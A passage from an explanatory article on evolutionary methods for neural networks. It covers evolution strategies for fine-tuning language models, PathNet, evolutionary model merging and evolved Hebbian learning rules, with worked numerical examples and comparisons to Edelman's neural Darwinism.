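θ is the list of the network's current weights and θ′ is the list after the update. N is the number of copies. For copy i, εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The copy's weights are θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise, and Rᵢ is its score, or reward. The mean and standard deviation of all the rewards are μ and s, so Zᵢ (the z-score) measures how far copy i was above or below average. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step.

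In this example, the two-weight network from the first section should output 3 for one input and −1 for the other. Its weights are (2, 2) and its fitness is 6. We set σ to 0.5, α to 0.25 and N to 4.

| Copy | Noise, ε | Weights of the copy | Reward | Z | Z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | (2.30, 1.60) | 6.7 | 1.4 | (0.84, −1.12) |
| 2 | (−1.0, −1.2) | (1.50, 1.40) | 6.1 | 0.2 | (−0.20, −0.24) |
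| 3 | (0.9, 1.1) | (2.45, 2.55) | 5.9 | −0.2 | (−0.18, −0.22) |
| 4 | (−0.4, 1.0) | (1.80, 2.50) | 5.3 | −1.4 | (0.56, −1.40) |

The last column adds up to (1.02, −2.98). Multiplying by α/N, or 0.0625, gives a step of about (0.06, −0.19). The new weights are (2.06, 1.81), with a fitness of 6.25.

The worst copy contributed as much to this improvement as the best one, because its noise pointed in the wrong direction and its negative z-score reversed it. Keeping only copy 1 would have given a higher fitness here, 6.7, but this advantage doesn't carry over to networks with billions of weights.

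### From video games to language models

The earliest evolution strategies kept the higher-scoring candidate, as in Ingo Rechenberg's 1965 version, which compared one parent solution with one offspring. Later versions replaced that choice with a weighted sum. Salimans and colleagues (2017) applied this method to deep networks and roughly matched reinforcement learning on control tasks and video games. They used populations of about 10,000 for networks with at most a few million weights, and most researchers assumed that the method would not work with billions.

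*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights. The largest model had 8 billion, and the population was only 30.

Storing 30 altered copies of such a model would take a great deal of memory, so their program keeps only a score and a seed, the starting number for a random number generator, for each copy. It uses the seed to generate noise, which it adds to the model's weights one layer at a time. After scoring the model, it generates the same noise again from the seed and subtracts it, so each altered network exists only during its test. The method also saves memory because it needs no gradients.

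Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the evolution strategy with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers | Evolution strategy |
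|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

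All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run but used one fixed set for the evolution strategy, so it had no tuning advantage. In a second experiment, they rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless training included a large enough penalty for differing from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without such a penalty.

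Later comparisons found smaller gaps. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a newer 4-billion-weight model on four tasks. The evolution strategy reached 78.6% on Countdown, compared with 74.5% for GRPO, and led by 1.5 to 5.2 points on the other three tasks. It needed 300 updates to do this, and after 100 it was well behind GRPO on chemistry questions.

### Coverage of solutions

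A user who can check answers may ask a model the same question many times and keep any answer that works. Researchers measure success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy on mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning usually gave the better first answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the evolution strategy typically matched it when models had two attempts at each problem, and did better with more. With enough attempts, some models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the original model, because training had concentrated them on a narrow range of answers.

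Hayes and colleagues compared trained versions of one model with 7 billion weights against the original on three tests. The version trained with the evolution strategy solved 84 problems that the original had failed and failed 24 that the original had solved. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, those counts were 52 and 106. The reinforcement learning versions of this model and the larger ones came from other teams' public releases, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

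Hayes and colleagues work at the same laboratory as much of Qiu's team, so results from a separate group are useful. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained three models on GSM8K and averaged their scores over six tests.

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
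| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | pass@1 | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| | pass@32 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | pass@1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| | pass@32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | pass@1 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| | pass@32 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

The pattern is the same, but most of the differences are small. On the largest model, the evolution strategy preserved coverage but did not improve the first answer.

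Researchers have continued working to make the method more efficient and more widely usable. *DART-ES* (2026) adds reweighting by difficulty and targeted replay to Qiu and colleagues' algorithm. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) addresses the long running times by splitting the search among subsets of the weights. It also describes EGGROLL, a method that uses a more compact form of noise so that engineers can test large populations together. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), altered copies each answer a question, and a majority vote decides which answers earn a reward. The copies contribute only their answers, from which a single "student" model learns.

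### Estimating a direction

Since every copy is discarded, the population seems to be used to measure how the score changes in random directions, one per copy. The weighted sum combines these measurements into an update step.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that some copies beat the original model early in training on Sudoku and Countdown. Later, all 30 copies in a round were usually worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

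An example with one weight, θ, shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is 10 − (θ − 3)² and the weight is now 2, which scores 9. Noise of +3 gives a weight of 5 and a score of 6. Noise of −3 gives a weight of −1 and a score of −6. Both copies score lower than the original, but the first scores higher than the second, so the update raises the weight. A small step to 2.5 raises the score to 9.75.

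Dailey and colleagues tried using less noise to produce better copies. More copies beat the original, but training made less progress. Very small changes to a language model's weights make its score jump erratically, and with little noise those jumps hide the difference between good and bad directions.

In another experiment, the program used only the noise from the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the full weighted sum. Selecting only the best copy therefore works to some extent, but the other copies hold further information.

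The estimate is still very rough. In Dailey and colleagues' simplest mathematical model, an update moves an average distance of α in the useful direction and about α√((d − 1)/N) in directions that don't matter, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the update moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. A larger population reduces the irrelevant movement but doesn't increase the useful movement. Training still works because moving in most directions hardly affects what the model does. Dailey and colleagues therefore distinguish the method from both gradient descent and other evolutionary algorithms.

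### The case for calling it evolution

Qiu and colleagues classify the method as an evolutionary algorithm, which recombines altered solutions according to their fitness. Ba and colleagues use the phrase "reward-aligned selection" in explaining how the method could broaden a model's coverage. On this view, the successor has 30 parents, and better parents influence it more.

Price's equation, which Fernando and colleagues applied to neuronal groups, gives this view some support. If the four copies in the worked example were animals that each left 1 + Z/2 offspring on average, they would leave 1.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3. Selection would then shift the population's average weights by (0.06, −0.19), the same step that the evolution strategy took. The two match whenever α is half of σ, a ratio that Hoy and colleagues adopted from Qiu's team, unless a copy scores more than two standard deviations below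 average, since an animal can't leave a negative number of offspring.

An evolution strategy therefore changes the average as selection would. But the same equation also covers the strengthening of a synapse, so a process can fit it without anything reproducing. After real selection among the four animals, the next generation would still contain distinct families, and one could later overtake another. NEAT protects such families by dividing its population into species. An evolution strategy reduces the population to a single point after every round, then adds fresh noise to that point to make the next copies. Copy 1 in one round is no more closely related to copy 1 in the next than to any other copy there.

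The altered copies vary, but none replicates, so they don't meet Fernando and colleagues' definition of a unit of selection. The central network has a line of successors but no competitors. Merged language models also combine several networks into one, but those networks have usually been trained separately first.

### Testing both views with a population of two

If competition between variants drives the improvement, a very small population should be a serious handicap. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that a population of two can be enough. By their count this means four altered networks, because the program tests each list of noise twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. The difference between the two rewards is A. Leaving out constants, the update is

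A₁ε₁ + A₂ε₂

Suppose each network attempts 16 problems. The network with the first noise vector added solves three more problems than the network with it subtracted, and for the second noise vector the difference is one. The update then moves the weights along both vectors, three times as far along the first.

Many programs convert these differences to z-scores. The z-scores of two unequal numbers are always +1 and −1, so the update becomes ε₁ − ε₂. The model moves away from the second noise even though adding it helped. The step also stays the same size when the differences are tiny, whereas without z-scores it would shrink.

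Cho and Han tested both versions on two tasks, GSM8K and sorting questions by type, using models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations of model and task with z-scores, but without them it rose in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K.

They also considered whether the collapse happened because right-or-wrong scoring often gives both networks in a pair the same score, leaving the program nothing to use. For the middle model on GSM8K, a pair tied about 19% of the time, so both pairs would tie in only about 4% of updates, too few for ties alone to have caused the collapse.

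The result favours the view that the population estimates a direction. Without z-scores, each pair's contribution does not depend on the other pair, so the two directions do not compete. Training fails when z-scores make them compete. The program uses the scores of both networks in a pair to measure a slope, then keeps neither network. A defender of the evolutionary view can reply that the two networks still compete, as Rechenberg's parent and offspring did, but Rechenberg kept the winner. Cho and Han also cite earlier work in which a single pair was enough when the reward was continuous.

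These tests covered one family of models, and Cho and Han do not claim that two is always enough. Z-scores are not always harmful either, since Ba and colleagues found that they improved training in their own setup. Cho and Han expect the distortion from z-scores to weaken as the population grows. Their experiment shows that an evolution strategy can work without competition between directions.

In one respect, the update is closer to Darwin III's learning rule than to animal breeding. Darwin III combines one value signal with each connection's recent activity, while an evolution strategy multiplies one score by the noise recently added to each weight. Neither method computes a separate error for each connection, and both keep updating the same network. But the score in an evolution strategy comes from a program outside the model, and the noise changes individual weights regardless of how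 neurons are grouped.

### What the deployed model retains

Training a model for 100 updates with 30 altered copies per update uses 3,000 copies in total. The final weights are the original weights plus a small, weighted share of the noise added to each copy, and none of the copies remains in the model as a working part. Anyone with the original model, the training settings, and the seed and score for each copy could in principle rebuild the final model.

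Hoy and colleagues measured how much of this noise builds up. If the updates had no useful direction, the weights would wander at random, and the square of the total distance after T updates would be about α²Td/N. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, T was 100, d was about 4 billion and N was 30, which gives a predicted distance of 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving the weights a distance of 1.00. Measured by distance, nearly everything the model retains from its discarded variants is therefore random drift.

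Most of that drift has little effect on the trained task. Ba and colleagues reset weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed least, and accuracy stayed broadly stable until they had undone a large majority of the changes. The largest changes were mostly in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals, and in the attention layers. Hoy and colleagues likewise found that normalisation weights departed from the random pattern.

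The drift may harm other abilities. After Hoy and colleagues trained a model with an evolution strategy on four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Ba and colleagues found that other abilities mostly survived, and attribute an earlier report of severe forgetting to training on too few examples.

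Deploying a single model also loses the benefit of having several variants. Ba and colleagues prove that taking one answer from each of several models is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as taking the same number from a single model with the same average accuracy. If two models solve a problem 90% and 10% of the time, one attempt from each succeeds 91% of the time, while two attempts by a model with 50% accuracy succeed 75% of the time. Training can pass some of this breadth on to the successor, but the other variants no longer contribute answers. In Edelman's theory, by contrast, the less successful neuronal groups remain in the brain with weaker synapses, alongside the more successful ones.

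## PathNet and merged language models: variants placed inside one network

NEAT and population-based training copy successful variants and keep them in separate networks. In Darwin III, the variants share one network and gain strength without being copied. Whether variants share a network and whether they are copied are separate choices, and engineers have combined them in other ways. PathNet uses copying to breed routes through a single large network. Evolutionary model merging breeds recipes for combining several trained language models into one.

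### How PathNet breeds pathways

When a network trains on a new task, it often loses what it learned from an earlier one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *PathNet*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) wanted many users to be able to train one giant network without damaging each other's work. They trained only part of the network for each task and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the part.

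A PathNet network has layers of modules, each of which is a small neural network. The simplest experiment used three layers of ten modules, with 20 neurons in each module. A pathway uses up to three modules per layer. The program adds the outputs of the active modules in one layer and sends the total to the active modules in the next. Each task has its own output layer.

A pathway's genotype is a list of nine module numbers, three for each layer. There are 175 ways to choose one, two or three modules from ten, so three layers allow about 5.4 million pathways through 30 modules.

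The program starts with 64 random genotypes, then repeats this cycle:

1. Choose two pathways at random.
2. Train each in turn on 800 images by gradient descent, changing only the weights on that pathway. Its fitness is the proportion of these images it classifies correctly.
3. Overwrite the loser's genotype with a copy of the winner's.
4. Mutate the copy. Each of its nine numbers has a one in nine chance of being selected for a random change of up to two in either direction.

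The program copies only the list of modules, while the weights stay where they are. Suppose pathway A uses modules 2, 5 and 9 in the first layer, and pathway B uses 5, 7 and 8. Training A changes module 5, so B will perform differently the next time the program tests it, although its genotype is the same. A network that NEAT keeps unchanged also keeps its abilities, but a good pathway in PathNet can lose them even after its list of modules is copied, because other pathways can retrain those modules.

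### Freezing a pathway for a second task

When the first task is finished, the program freezes the weights on the best pathway. It resets all the other modules to random weights and starts a new population of pathways for the second task. These can use the frozen modules but can't change them, so the network can still do the first task.

Fernando and colleagues compared PathNet with learning the second task from scratch and with fine-tuning a fixed pathway that had learned the first.

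| Tasks | Measure | From scratch | Fine-tuning | PathNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten-digit tasks | Generations to learn both (fewer is better) | 195 | 229 | 167 |
| Atari games | Relative score during training on the second game | 1 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Three games in a 3D world | Relative score during training on the second game | 1 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

The game averages depend heavily on a few good results. In the 3D games, one of the six transfers scored 2.95, and the other five averaged 0.93, slightly worse than learning from scratch. Without the best Atari transfer, PathNet's average falls to 1.17 and fine-tuning's to 1.05. Fernando and colleagues also reported the best runs from a search over training settings. For Atari, they tried 243 settings for PathNet and 45 for the other methods, which gave PathNet more chances of a lucky run. The experiments showed that evolved pathways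 could reuse earlier learning, but only in small networks and with uneven benefits.

### Are the pathways active together?

In the image tasks, the program tries pathways one after another. In the games, 64 workers run at once, each playing its own copy of the game through its own pathway, and all of them update the same weights. Signals in one worker's game don't enter another's, so one pathway can affect another only by changing the weights they share.

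A partial exception occurs when the network learns a second game, because the frozen pathway from the first stays active beside the new one. The program adds their outputs in each layer, so the old pathway's activity affects what the new one receives. But the frozen pathway has already won its competition and no longer learns. The signals also travel only from one layer to the next, without the two-way exchange that reentry requires.

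### An earlier model without copying

PathNet developed from a model of how evolution might work in the brain. In *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, Fernando, Vasas and colleagues (2011) simulated a network in which many overlapping routes compete, and success strengthens a route rather than copying it. At each junction, the strengths of the connections determine how likely activity is to take each exit.

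Suppose activity takes one route 75% of the time and another 25%, and the rarer route earns a higher reward. When the program compares them, it multiplies the strength of the rarer route's connection by 1.1 and the other's by 0.9, then rescales both so the chances add up to 100%. The rarer route's chance rises to 29%, and the other's falls to 71%. Connections that both routes use stay the same.

The program adds each new route as a bypass, with a weak connection through a different node, and leaves the original route in place. The network can then try a variation on a route and still use the old one. This partly answers the objection that strengthening, unlike copying, puts a good solution at risk whenever that solution changes.

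The 2011 model is closer to Edelman's theory than PathNet is, because its variants share a network and gain strength in place. But in the main version only one node is active at a time, so two routes can't exchange signals while active. Fernando and colleagues also said they did not believe the brain used precisely this algorithm.

### Evolving recipes for merging language models

Model merging combines the weights or layers of trained models without further training by gradient descent. Engineers had mostly done this by trial and error. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to find better combinations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the research in January 2025.

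Their first method mixes weights. It works with models that engineers have fine-tuned from the same base model, so that corresponding weights have related functions. A simple version of the mixture is

θ_new = θ_base + Σ λₖ(θₖ − θ_base)

Here θ_base is the list of weights in the base model, θₖ is the list in fine-tuned model k, and λₖ sets how much of that model's changes to include. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in a Japanese model and 0.7 in a mathematics model. If both values of λ are 0.5, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, so the two changes almost cancel out.

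Akiba and colleagues used a more elaborate version that reduces this problem. It drops some changes at random, enlarges the rest to compensate, and leaves out changes that go against the overall direction for a given weight. Each source model has two settings, its influence and the proportion of its changes to keep, so a recipe for three source models contains only six numbers.

The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws recipes at random around a central one, tests the merged models and moves the centre towards the recipes that did well, much as altered copies shift the central weights in an evolution strategy. Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024) describes the fittest models as surviving to repopulate the next generation, but CMA-ES draws new recipes from the shifted distribution, not from surviving models.

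The second method stacks layers from different models without changing their weights. For two models with 64 layers in total, the program lists all the layers in order three times, which gives 192 places. It can switch each place on or off, so there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible stacks. The program also evolves factors that rescale signals as they pass between layers, because a layer may not work well with input from a layer it did not originally follow.

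### The Japanese mathematics model

Akiba and colleagues merged one Japanese model with two English mathematics models, each with 7 billion weights. They scored merging recipes on 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese and tested the final models on 250 others.

| Model | Japanese maths problems solved | Average on general Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6% | 66.1 |
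| First mathematics source model | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Second mathematics source model | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Best result from fine-tuning one source model | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Mixed weights, standard settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Mixed weights, evolved settings | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Evolved stack of layers | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Evolved mixture, then evolved stack | 55.2% | 66.2 |

The search for better settings added about 17 points to the mixed model's score. The fine-tuned models trained on the same 1,069 problems, so the evolved mixture made better use of that small set. Part of the improvement was in language rather than mathematics, because an answer counted as correct only if the model gave its reasoning in Japanese. When Akiba and colleagues studied a stacked model built from larger source models, they found problems on which the mathematics model had reasoned correctly but replied in English.

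The combined method merged two 13-billion-weight models that had solved 13.2% and 8.0% of the problems, and the resulting model solved 34.0%. A similar merger produced a model that answered questions about images in Japanese better than its English source.

### Later merging methods

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, evolved a population of models instead of a recipe for merging fixed ones. Their program chooses two models from an archive and a random point in their weights. It blends the weights in one proportion before that point and in the reverse proportion after it. The resulting model enters the archive if it does better than the worst model there.

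To keep the archive varied, the program limits the fitness available from each test example and divides it among the models that succeed. Suppose each problem is worth one point, A and B solve problems 1, 2 and 3, and C solves only problems 1 and 4. Each model gets a third of a point for problem 1, A and B each get half a point for problems 2 and 3, and C gets the whole point for problem 4. All three have a fitness of 1.33, although C solved one fewer problem. The program then favours pairs of parents in which the second succeeds where the first fails. NEAT also makes networks share fitness, but it groups them by the similarity of their genomes rather than by what they can do.

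In a test on handwritten digits, this method evolved small classifiers from random weights in about an hour, while CMA-ES took 15 hours to reach about the same accuracy. Abrantes and colleagues also used the method to merge language models and image generators.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation the search requires. *Model Merging* (2026) describes MERGE³, which combined a mathematics model with models for Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese. The merged models were 10–20% more accurate than either parent model on translated school problems. *EvoGM* (2026) argues that random changes waste many tests, and trains a generator to propose recipes instead. It uses the best merged models from one round as starting models for the next.

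Evolution may not be necessary for much of this work. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which mixture to try next, can find competitive mixtures with far fewer tests. The survey describes evolutionary algorithms as more useful for finding new arrangements of layers.

### What remains of the parents

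Mixing weights leaves none of the source models working inside the merged network. In the example above, it contains the weight 1.05 in place of 1.4 and 0.7, so the two source models cannot compete within it.

Stacking preserves more of the original models. The best stack in the 7-billion-weight experiment began with nearly all the layers of one model and later alternated between layers from both. As it processed text, layers from one model acted on signals from the other, so parts of formerly separate networks influenced each other's activity.

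Those layers, however, belonged to the same recipe and were selected or rejected together. The competition was between whole recipes, which the program built and scored separately, and the finished model contains only the winning one.

### Why sharing a network is not enough

| System | Where the variants sit | How success carries on | Do competing variants signal each other while acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
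| NEAT | Separate networks | Copying | No |
| Akiba and colleagues' merging | Separate merged models | Shifting the search towards good recipes | No |
| PathNet | One network | Copying pathway descriptions, plus gradient descent | No |
| The 2011 path model | One network | Strengthening | No |
| Darwin III | One network | Strengthening | Yes |

Putting variants in one network matters only if it changes how they affect each other. A programmer could store all 150 networks of a NEAT population in one file and call them a single network with 150 unconnected parts, but the program would still breed them exactly as before. In PathNet, sharing a network does make a difference, because training one pathway can improve or damage another. However, this influence operates between tests rather than during perception or action.

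PathNet's modules resemble a repertoire more closely than AmoebaNet's repeated cells do. The modules in a layer start with different random weights, and any of them can process the same signal. But unlike the neurons in a neuronal group, the neurons within a module do not connect to one another, and modules in the same layer do not connect either.

Selection also works differently. Neuronal groups compete by responding to the same signal, whereas PathNet's program selects which modules to switch on before the signal arrives, and the others do not respond. Unlike losing neuronal groups, PathNet's losing variants do not last, because the population tends to converge on a single pathway and the program erases what the unused modules have learned before the second task begins.

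Fernando and colleagues compare PathNet with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that they think determine which parts of the cortex are active and able to learn. Under this hypothesis, a brain might choose among its circuits without needing to copy them. The researchers also suggest that reinforcement learning could replace PathNet's tournaments, so copying isn't essential to the design either.

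A version of PathNet closer to Edelman's theory would have many modules that respond to the same input, connections in both directions between them, and value circuits like Darwin III's. These features do not require genotypes or tournaments.

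## Evolved learning rules: networks that keep changing while they run

Most of the bred networks described so far either keep the same weights while they run or change them by gradient descent. Engineers can instead breed the rules by which a network's own activity changes its weights. Each network then learns during its lifetime, and the program selects the rules that led to the best behaviour. These two nested levels resemble those in Edelman's theory, in which somatic selection works within an inheritance shaped by evolutionary selection.

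In 2000, Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai evolved learning rules for a simple robot navigation task, using networks of 12 neurons and only four kinds of rule. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave each connection its own rule, in networks with up to 91,328 changeable connections.

### One synapse over three steps

Hebbian learning, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, changes a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. In the simplest version, the connection strengthens when both neurons are active together. Najarro and Risi used a more general rule:

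Δw = η(Aoᵢoⱼ + Boᵢ + Coⱼ + D)

Δw is the change in the weight, oᵢ is the activity of the sending neuron and oⱼ is the activity of the receiving neuron. A sets the effect of their joint activity, B and C set the effect of each neuron alone, and D adds a constant increase or decrease. The learning rate, η, scales the total. Evolution sets these five numbers separately for each synapse, and they stay the same throughout the network's life.

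Suppose a synapse has A = 1, B = −0.5, C = 0.2, D = 0.1 and η = 0.1, and its weight starts at 0.05.

| Step | oᵢ | oⱼ | Aoᵢoⱼ | Boᵢ | Coⱼ | D | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.40 | 0.18 | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.07 |

If B were 0.5 instead of −0.5, the third step would leave the weight unchanged. Two synapses can therefore respond differently to identical activity.

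Every lifetime begins with new random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. The program runs the network on a task, applies the learning rules at each step and records the total reward as fitness. The network receives no reward while it runs. An evolution strategy then moves the rules' coefficients, rather than the weights, towards values that scored well. The program discards the weights the network learned, so the inheritance is not Lamarckian.

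### Driving and walking from random weights

In a car-racing game, the network receives images of a track and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. Najarro and Risi tested the best evolved rules on 100 drives, each with different random starting weights. The average score was 872, compared with 711 for a network whose weights they had evolved directly and then kept fixed. PPO, the reinforcement learning method, had scored 865 in earlier work. None of these scores reached 900, the usual standard for solving the game.

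The second task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk as far as possible in 1,000 steps. During evolution, the robot was sometimes intact and sometimes had a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested it with a damaged left front leg, which it had not had during evolution.

| Robot's body | Used during evolution? | Distance with evolved rules | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
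| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The fixed-weight network walked further with the two familiar bodies but hardly moved with the new one. The network with evolved rules walked less than half as far with the new body as with the familiar ones, but it could still walk. These are the best results from a single evolutionary run, and the distances with the new injury varied widely. Najarro and Risi did not know why some sets of rules worked with the new injury and others did not.

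They also damaged the network itself by setting a third of its weights to zero partway through a walk. The rules restored a working pattern within about ten steps. By stopping the updates at different times, they found that the random weights needed only 30 to 80 updates to reach values that worked well.

### Learning or keeping time?

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, found that the weight changes made by some evolved rules help produce a robot's gait. They used the same kind of rule, but after each update they divided the weights in each layer by the largest one. In a simulated running robot, the weights then rose and fell in time with its stride. When the researchers paused the updates, the robot could no longer move. They concluded that evolution had tuned a "co-dynamic system" rather than a way of learning.

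Najarro and Risi's four-legged robot, by contrast, could keep walking after its weights stopped updating. The two experiments used different bodies, and Najarro and Risi let the robot's weights grow without limit, so either difference might explain the conflicting results.

Dittrich and colleagues prevented most of the cycling by updating the weights less often and averaging the neurons' activity over several steps. The running robot's weights then settled soon after it started, and pausing the updates had little effect. It scored an average of 7,394, compared with about 3,500 for a fixed-weight network with the same number of evolved parameters. A larger network trained with PPO scored 9,645.

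The settled weights look more like the result of experience. But when the researchers made the robot collide with a 50-kilogram pendulum, its weights changed briefly and then returned almost exactly to their earlier values. This is useful for recovering from a knock, but it also means that the collision had no lasting effect, whereas experiential selection in Edelman's theory changes how an animal responds later.

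The advantage with unfamiliar injuries did hold up in this group's experiments. The group evolved rules for a four-legged robot that was either intact or had one shortened front leg, then tested them with a shortened rear leg instead. PPO did much better with the bodies it had trained on, but the evolved rules did better with the new injuries. The weights kept cycling in every run, even with the settings that had made them settle in the running robot.

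### Evolved plasticity in 2025 and 2026

Plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with activity, can help controllers evolved in simulation work on a real robot. Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, evolved controllers for a six-legged robot modelled on a dung beetle. In simulation, networks with fixed weights did about as well as networks with evolved learning rules. The real robot barely moved in 20 seconds with the fixed-weight networks, but walked at about 7 centimetres a second with the best network that had evolved rules.

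Leung and colleagues also tested an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory in its activity while its weights stay fixed. It had slightly more evolved parameters than the network with Hebbian rules (22,686 against 21,760) and did slightly better in simulation, but it also barely moved the real robot. The number of evolved parameters therefore doesn't explain the Hebbian network's advantage on the real robot. The test covered three controllers of each type, too few to show how reliably that advantage would appear on other machines.

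Engineers can divide the work between evolution and learning in several ways. *FireFly-P* (2026) evolves a plasticity rule, then uses a specialised chip to keep applying it to a network of spiking neurons. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) evolves a controller's weights, then adds Hebbian learning.

Having plasticity available does not always help evolution. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) generated 50,000 networks at random from short genomes and tested them on balancing a pole, using one learning rate for all the synapses in a network. Among networks that were already competent but imperfect, a negative rate usually worked better than a positive one. A negative rate makes the rule anti-Hebbian, meaning that it weakens connections between neurons that are active together. Medvid and colleagues suggest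 that this prevents runaway growth.

The researchers then doubled the force of gravity halfway through a trial, and in a separate test made the pole ten times heavier. They switched plasticity on only when the change happened, to test whether the networks could adapt. Among one group of competent networks, about 85% still improved, and across the experiment the gains were roughly two-thirds of those with plasticity on throughout. But the researchers had searched for the best settings for each network separately. In the original task, using one setting for that whole group lost 86% of the possible gain.

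When evolution had to find the settings itself, plasticity did not improve fitness. Pole balancing was too easy to show a difference, because every version reached a perfect score within two generations. A harder task was to swing up a two-part arm whose lower part suddenly doubled in mass. On that task, networks with evolved plasticity scored 0.775 and those with frozen weights scored 0.786. Evolution had found wiring that worked with either mass, so there was little need for learning. Natural selection could in principle favour robust wiring over learning in the same way.

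### Is anything selected during a lifetime?

Najarro and Risi's networks have random variation, local changes in connection strength and inherited limits on what experience can do, all of which have counterparts in experiential selection. But the variation in a primary repertoire provides many alternative responses to a signal, some of which experience favours, whereas the networks' random starting weights seem closer to noise that the evolved rules overcome. The rules still worked when Najarro and Risi drew the weights from a different distribution, and evolving the starting weights as well did not speed up evolution.

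The inherited information is also far more detailed than in Edelman's theory, where genes don't specify individual connections. Najarro and Risi's robot has 12,288 synapses and a genome of 61,440 numbers, five for every synapse. Such a genome can individually direct each connection towards a useful role, which leaves less for selection to do. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, and its meta-review repeated a reviewer's point that these rules are hard to relate to those of real synapses.

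Medvid and colleagues' genomes are closer to Edelman's picture in this respect. In each genome, 54 numbers govern how simulated chemicals spread and how cells divide and grow connections, and two more govern plasticity. But growth has no random element, so the same genome always produces the same network. Edelman's theory has both a compact inheritance and variation between individuals, while each of these systems has only one.

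Competition is another weak point. According to *Variability of Neuronal Responses*, competition among neurons in Edelman's theory begins with competition among their synapses. Najarro and Risi's rule uses only the activity of the two neurons that a synapse joins, so one connection can strengthen without another weakening. Dittrich and colleagues divide a layer's weights by the largest one, which introduces a simple form of competition. If a layer has weights of 1 and 0.5, and activity raises the first to 1.25, the division changes them to 1 and 0.4, so the second connection weakens although its own rule made no change.

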